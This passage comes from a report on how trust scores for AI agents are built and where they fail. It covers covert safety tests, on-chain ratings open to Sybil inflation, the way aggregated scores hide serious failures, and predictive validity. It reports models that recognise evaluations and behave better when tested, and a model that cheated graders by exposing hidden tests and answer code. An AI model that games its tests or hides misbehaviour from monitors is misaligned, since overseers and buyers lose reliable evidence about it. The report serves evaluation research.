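The safety points come from covert tests. The marketplace starts a session that looks like ordinary work, adds a few turns of realistic conversation, and then asks the agent to do something harmful. It grades most replies by matching them against fixed text patterns, and has at least three undisclosed models vote on the unclear ones. Tests of more serious harm carry more weight.

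An agent could fail every safety test and still score 900 points if it got full marks elsewhere. Stone prevents such an agent from reaching any trust tier by requiring a safety score of at least 60 for the standard tier and 80 for the highest. But the draft also has an "escrow modifier" with no safety requirement. It falls from 1 towards a minimum of 0.25 as an agent's total rises, so the agent with 900 points would get 0.28, almost the best possible terms.

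The draft's example of a safety calculation uses the wrong maximum score. Of the twelve tests, eight have a weight of 1, three have 0.6 and one has 0.3, so the maximum is 10.1, but the draft gives it as 12, the number of tests. An agent that earned 9.0 should therefore score 89, which meets the highest tier's safety requirement, but would instead score 75, which does not.

Bousetouane's ProofAgent Harness gives the customer more control over the test's design. Before testing begins, an expert sets the goals, the scoring rules, the priorities and the personas of the judges. This suits a company testing its own agent, but scores from different companies' setups aren't comparable. In Bousetouane's experiments with customer-support, medical, privacy and coding agents, strong agents' failures were usually limited to particular measures or turns, which a single overall score can't show.

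### Public ratings

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes keeping agents' reputations on a blockchain, a public record that no single company controls. The draft standard has one registry for agents' identities, one for customers' ratings and one for independent checks of the agents' work. Under the proposal, the checks would be stronger when more money or potential harm is at stake, so a medical diagnosis would get stronger checks than a pizza order.

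In a fuller version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, customers rate an agent from 0 to 100, and anyone can retrieve the average. The text warns that people can inflate the average by creating many false identities (a Sybil attack). It relies on other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust.

The standard has been in use on Ethereum since January 2026 and soon spread to two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on all three up to 13 May. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file listing at least one service.

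Xiong and colleagues conclude that the ratings can't serve as a trust signal. The deployed version of the rating system lets reviewers enter any number and label it as they like, so a 99 for uptime and a 4 for quality may go into the same average. A fake rating cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
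| Reviewers flagged as coordinated false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some of those flags may be mistaken, since the researchers inferred coordination from patterns in the data. But according to *AgentValve* (2026), which summarises the study, more than 98% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Honest reviewers therefore look much like dishonest ones. *AgentValve* also notes that one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a threshold of 90.

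Independent checks would be better evidence than ratings. However, Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the registry for these checks, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) reports that the registry wasn't yet meaningfully populated.

The schemes treat a rare but serious failure very differently. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly in 99 tests, then uses an undeclared tool to leak a customer's card details in the hundredth. For SwarmScore, assume the 99 tests each have a weight of 1 and the leak has the highest weight, 1.5.

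| Scheme | Result |
|---|---|
| AgentTrust | 0 |
| SwarmScore | Safety score of 98 out of 100 |
| Princeton | Overall score unaffected by the leak; safety 0.99 |
| ERC-8004, if a customer had rated each run 100 or 0 | Average of 99 |

### Whether a score predicts later failures

These schemes are mostly designs, and no published study appears to have tested whether agents that score higher on a named trust scheme fail less often. Red Hat's post gives no such results. Stone lists that link as an assumption to test 90 days after launch. The draft requires a full review of the tests if safety scores explain less than 30% of the variation in real incidents, so a score could meet the standard and still leave 70% of the variation unexplained.

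The draft also requires marketplaces to tell sellers, when testing starts, that "Most agents score above 75/100", although the tests still have to go through trials with volunteers.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that people should judge a ranking by this kind of prediction. They would rank agents on one set of tasks and check whether the order holds on another. In their field, industrial maintenance, that could mean ranking agents on cooling equipment and then testing them on hydraulic pumps.

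A competition with 149 teams scored agents on both a public leaderboard and a hidden test. Among 20 teams in the planning contest, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden test. The public ranking was a decent guide to which agents were better, but if a buyer required a public score of 80, an agent that just met it could be expected to score about 69 on the hidden test. In the execution contest, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

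Patel and colleagues also sketch a score that rises with an agent's average result and falls if its results vary between tasks or its rank changes from one test to another. They haven't yet set the weights or validated the score in a study.

OpenAI has come closest to a real test of prediction, but it tested models rather than agents with a trust score. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers replayed past user conversations with a new model and counted how often it misbehaved. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they used about 1.3 million conversations and four models. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at data from real use.

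When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made of deliberately difficult prompts. Few changes were that large, and OpenAI was testing its own method on its own models. But OpenAI fixed its predictions in advance, which is good practice, and the result suggests that a score based on ordinary requests would predict ordinary failures better than one based on hard cases, the only kind SwarmScore's covert safety tests use.

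### Scores that outlive the agent

A score applies to the configuration that was tested. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark tracked by Princeton University's *HAL*, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better after the team replaced its own harness with one built on Claude Code and corrected some grading errors. The improvement led the team to declare the benchmark solved. Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness per benchmark and warn that another could give a quite different reliability profile.

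Public ratings belong to an identity, though, and the agent behind the identity can change. Suppose an agent has 200 ratings that average 95 when its owner switches to a cheaper model, and the next 20 customers rate it 50 on average. Its overall average is still 90.9, so anyone who requires 90 would still hire it. Under ERC-8004, an identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so a newcomer could buy an identity with a good reputation and run a different agent under it.

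### Agents that recognise a test

A test score is misleading if an agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 4% of ordinary requests but never in a test it recognises. Its measured rate will be 2% if it recognises half of the tests, and 0.2% if it recognises 95% of them.

Models can often recognise when they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2025 that found this ability and showed that it grew with model size. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so this figure is probably a minimum for how often the model recognised the test.

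A model's ability to tell tests from real use is hard to measure. The usual method is to show the model transcripts of both and ask which are which. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that the choice of model used to write the "real use" transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in results and could change which model ranked as the most aware. A question that worked well for detecting one model's awareness could do no better than chance with another.

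The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which researchers made models more or less aware of being tested. The models' safety-related behaviour shifted, but the size and direction of the shift varied. When other researchers added thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removed them, the rate of covert actions changed. But a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models found that this kind of editing had small effects at most.

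We therefore don't know how large the error in a particular agent's trust score is, or whether the score is too high or too low. Training can make this problem worse. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that when OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to act covertly less often, the training also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from that awareness.

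SwarmScore's covert sessions imitate ordinary work so that agents won't recognize them as tests. But the marketplace, rather than a customer, pays for them, so an agent that could see payment records might learn to spot the tests.

### Three estimates from the same runs

An agent can also raise its score by cheating the grader. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in that harness. In some runs, the model exposed hidden tests or found source code that contained the expected answer.

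The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, but there is a reason to use each rule. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the agent can do the work honestly. Discarding the runs avoids guessing what the model would have done without the shortcut, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes shows how high the model would score on a test with a grader that misses cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

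A trust score for GPT-5.6 Sol would have to use one of these rules, and a reader who saw only the score wouldn't know which. The cheating rate is more relevant to trust than any of the estimates, so it should appear separately. Measuring it requires reading the records of each run, which *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends for agent tests in general.

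METR found it reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. If future models show much less bad behaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. A rising trust score could therefore mean either that agents are behaving better or that they are hiding more of their bad behaviour.

### Repairing the scores

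#### Profiles and minimum thresholds

The simplest fix is to publish the results separately. A busy buyer may not read twelve numbers, but another agent can, so serving agents is a weak reason to combine the results into one score.

A buyer can then set a minimum for each measure. A buyer who required at least 0.75 on all three parts of the Princeton average would reject GPT-5.5 based on the benchmark where its consistency was 0.61, even though its overall score was 0.79. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using such thresholds to decide whether an agent can move from a pilot to full use. They would set higher thresholds for agents that act without human approval.

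Thresholds need to allow for measurement error. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 on each of three measures, an agent's true score is 0.80 on all three, and each test result has a standard error of 0.04. The agent has about an 11% chance of falling below the threshold on any one measure, and about a 28% chance of failing at least one if the errors are independent. Measurement error can also let an agent pass when its true score is below the threshold. The shop should check the margin of error and retest agents that score close to the threshold.

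#### Vetoes

A veto like AgentTrust's stops good results from cancelling out a serious failure. It works best for rules that ordinary code can check, such as a ban on sending money to an account not named in the order. If a model judges whether the agent broke the rule, it would be fairer to suspend the score until a person has read the record of the run.

#### Hidden tests that change

Developers can't easily tune an agent to pass tests they haven't seen. SwarmScore keeps its list of at least 50 prompts secret, retires the most-used 10% each month and adds 10 to 15 new ones. At that rate, replacing the original 50 would take seven or eight months even if the oldest were always retired first, so a leaked prompt could stay useful to developers for months.

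Changing the tests also makes scores hard to compare. If an agent scores 85 in March and 78 in June, it may have got worse or the new prompts may be harder. Keeping some of the same secret prompts in both versions would help distinguish the two. Keeping prompts secret doesn't prevent an agent from recognizing a test, though, because it can notice that a request looks like one without having seen it before.

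#### Expiry dates

A score should expire when the agent's configuration changes, and after a fixed time even if it doesn't. SwarmScore uses results from the past 90 days and marks a score as provisional for 30 days after it detects a major model update. This safeguard works only if the update is detected, and a developer can change an agent's behaviour just as much by editing its prompt, without anybody outside the company knowing.

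A date also doesn't help if the agent changes the day after its test. It would be better for testers to record the exact model version, prompt and tools, and for the seller to confirm that the agent on sale still matches that record. Buyers would need a way to check that claim, such as occasional retests.

#### Independent testers

These schemes often come from people with a commercial interest in agent testing. Stone's company and Bousetouane's, for example, both build products around it. That doesn't make their methods wrong, but it is a reason to want outside checks.

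Evaluators can be more or less independent of the developer whose model they test. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

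OpenAI notes that the most informative evidence about a model's behaviour is often available only to the company that built it, because real conversations are private and laboratories usually can't share them. The method that predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour is therefore hard for outside testers to use in full.

A tester must also be free to give no score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. SwarmScore similarly shows "TBD" for safety when an agent has had fewer than ten tests. Ten is a low minimum, since an agent that passed all ten could still plausibly fail a quarter of such tests. If a marketplace ranks unscored agents last, sellers will press testers for a score even when the evidence can't support one.
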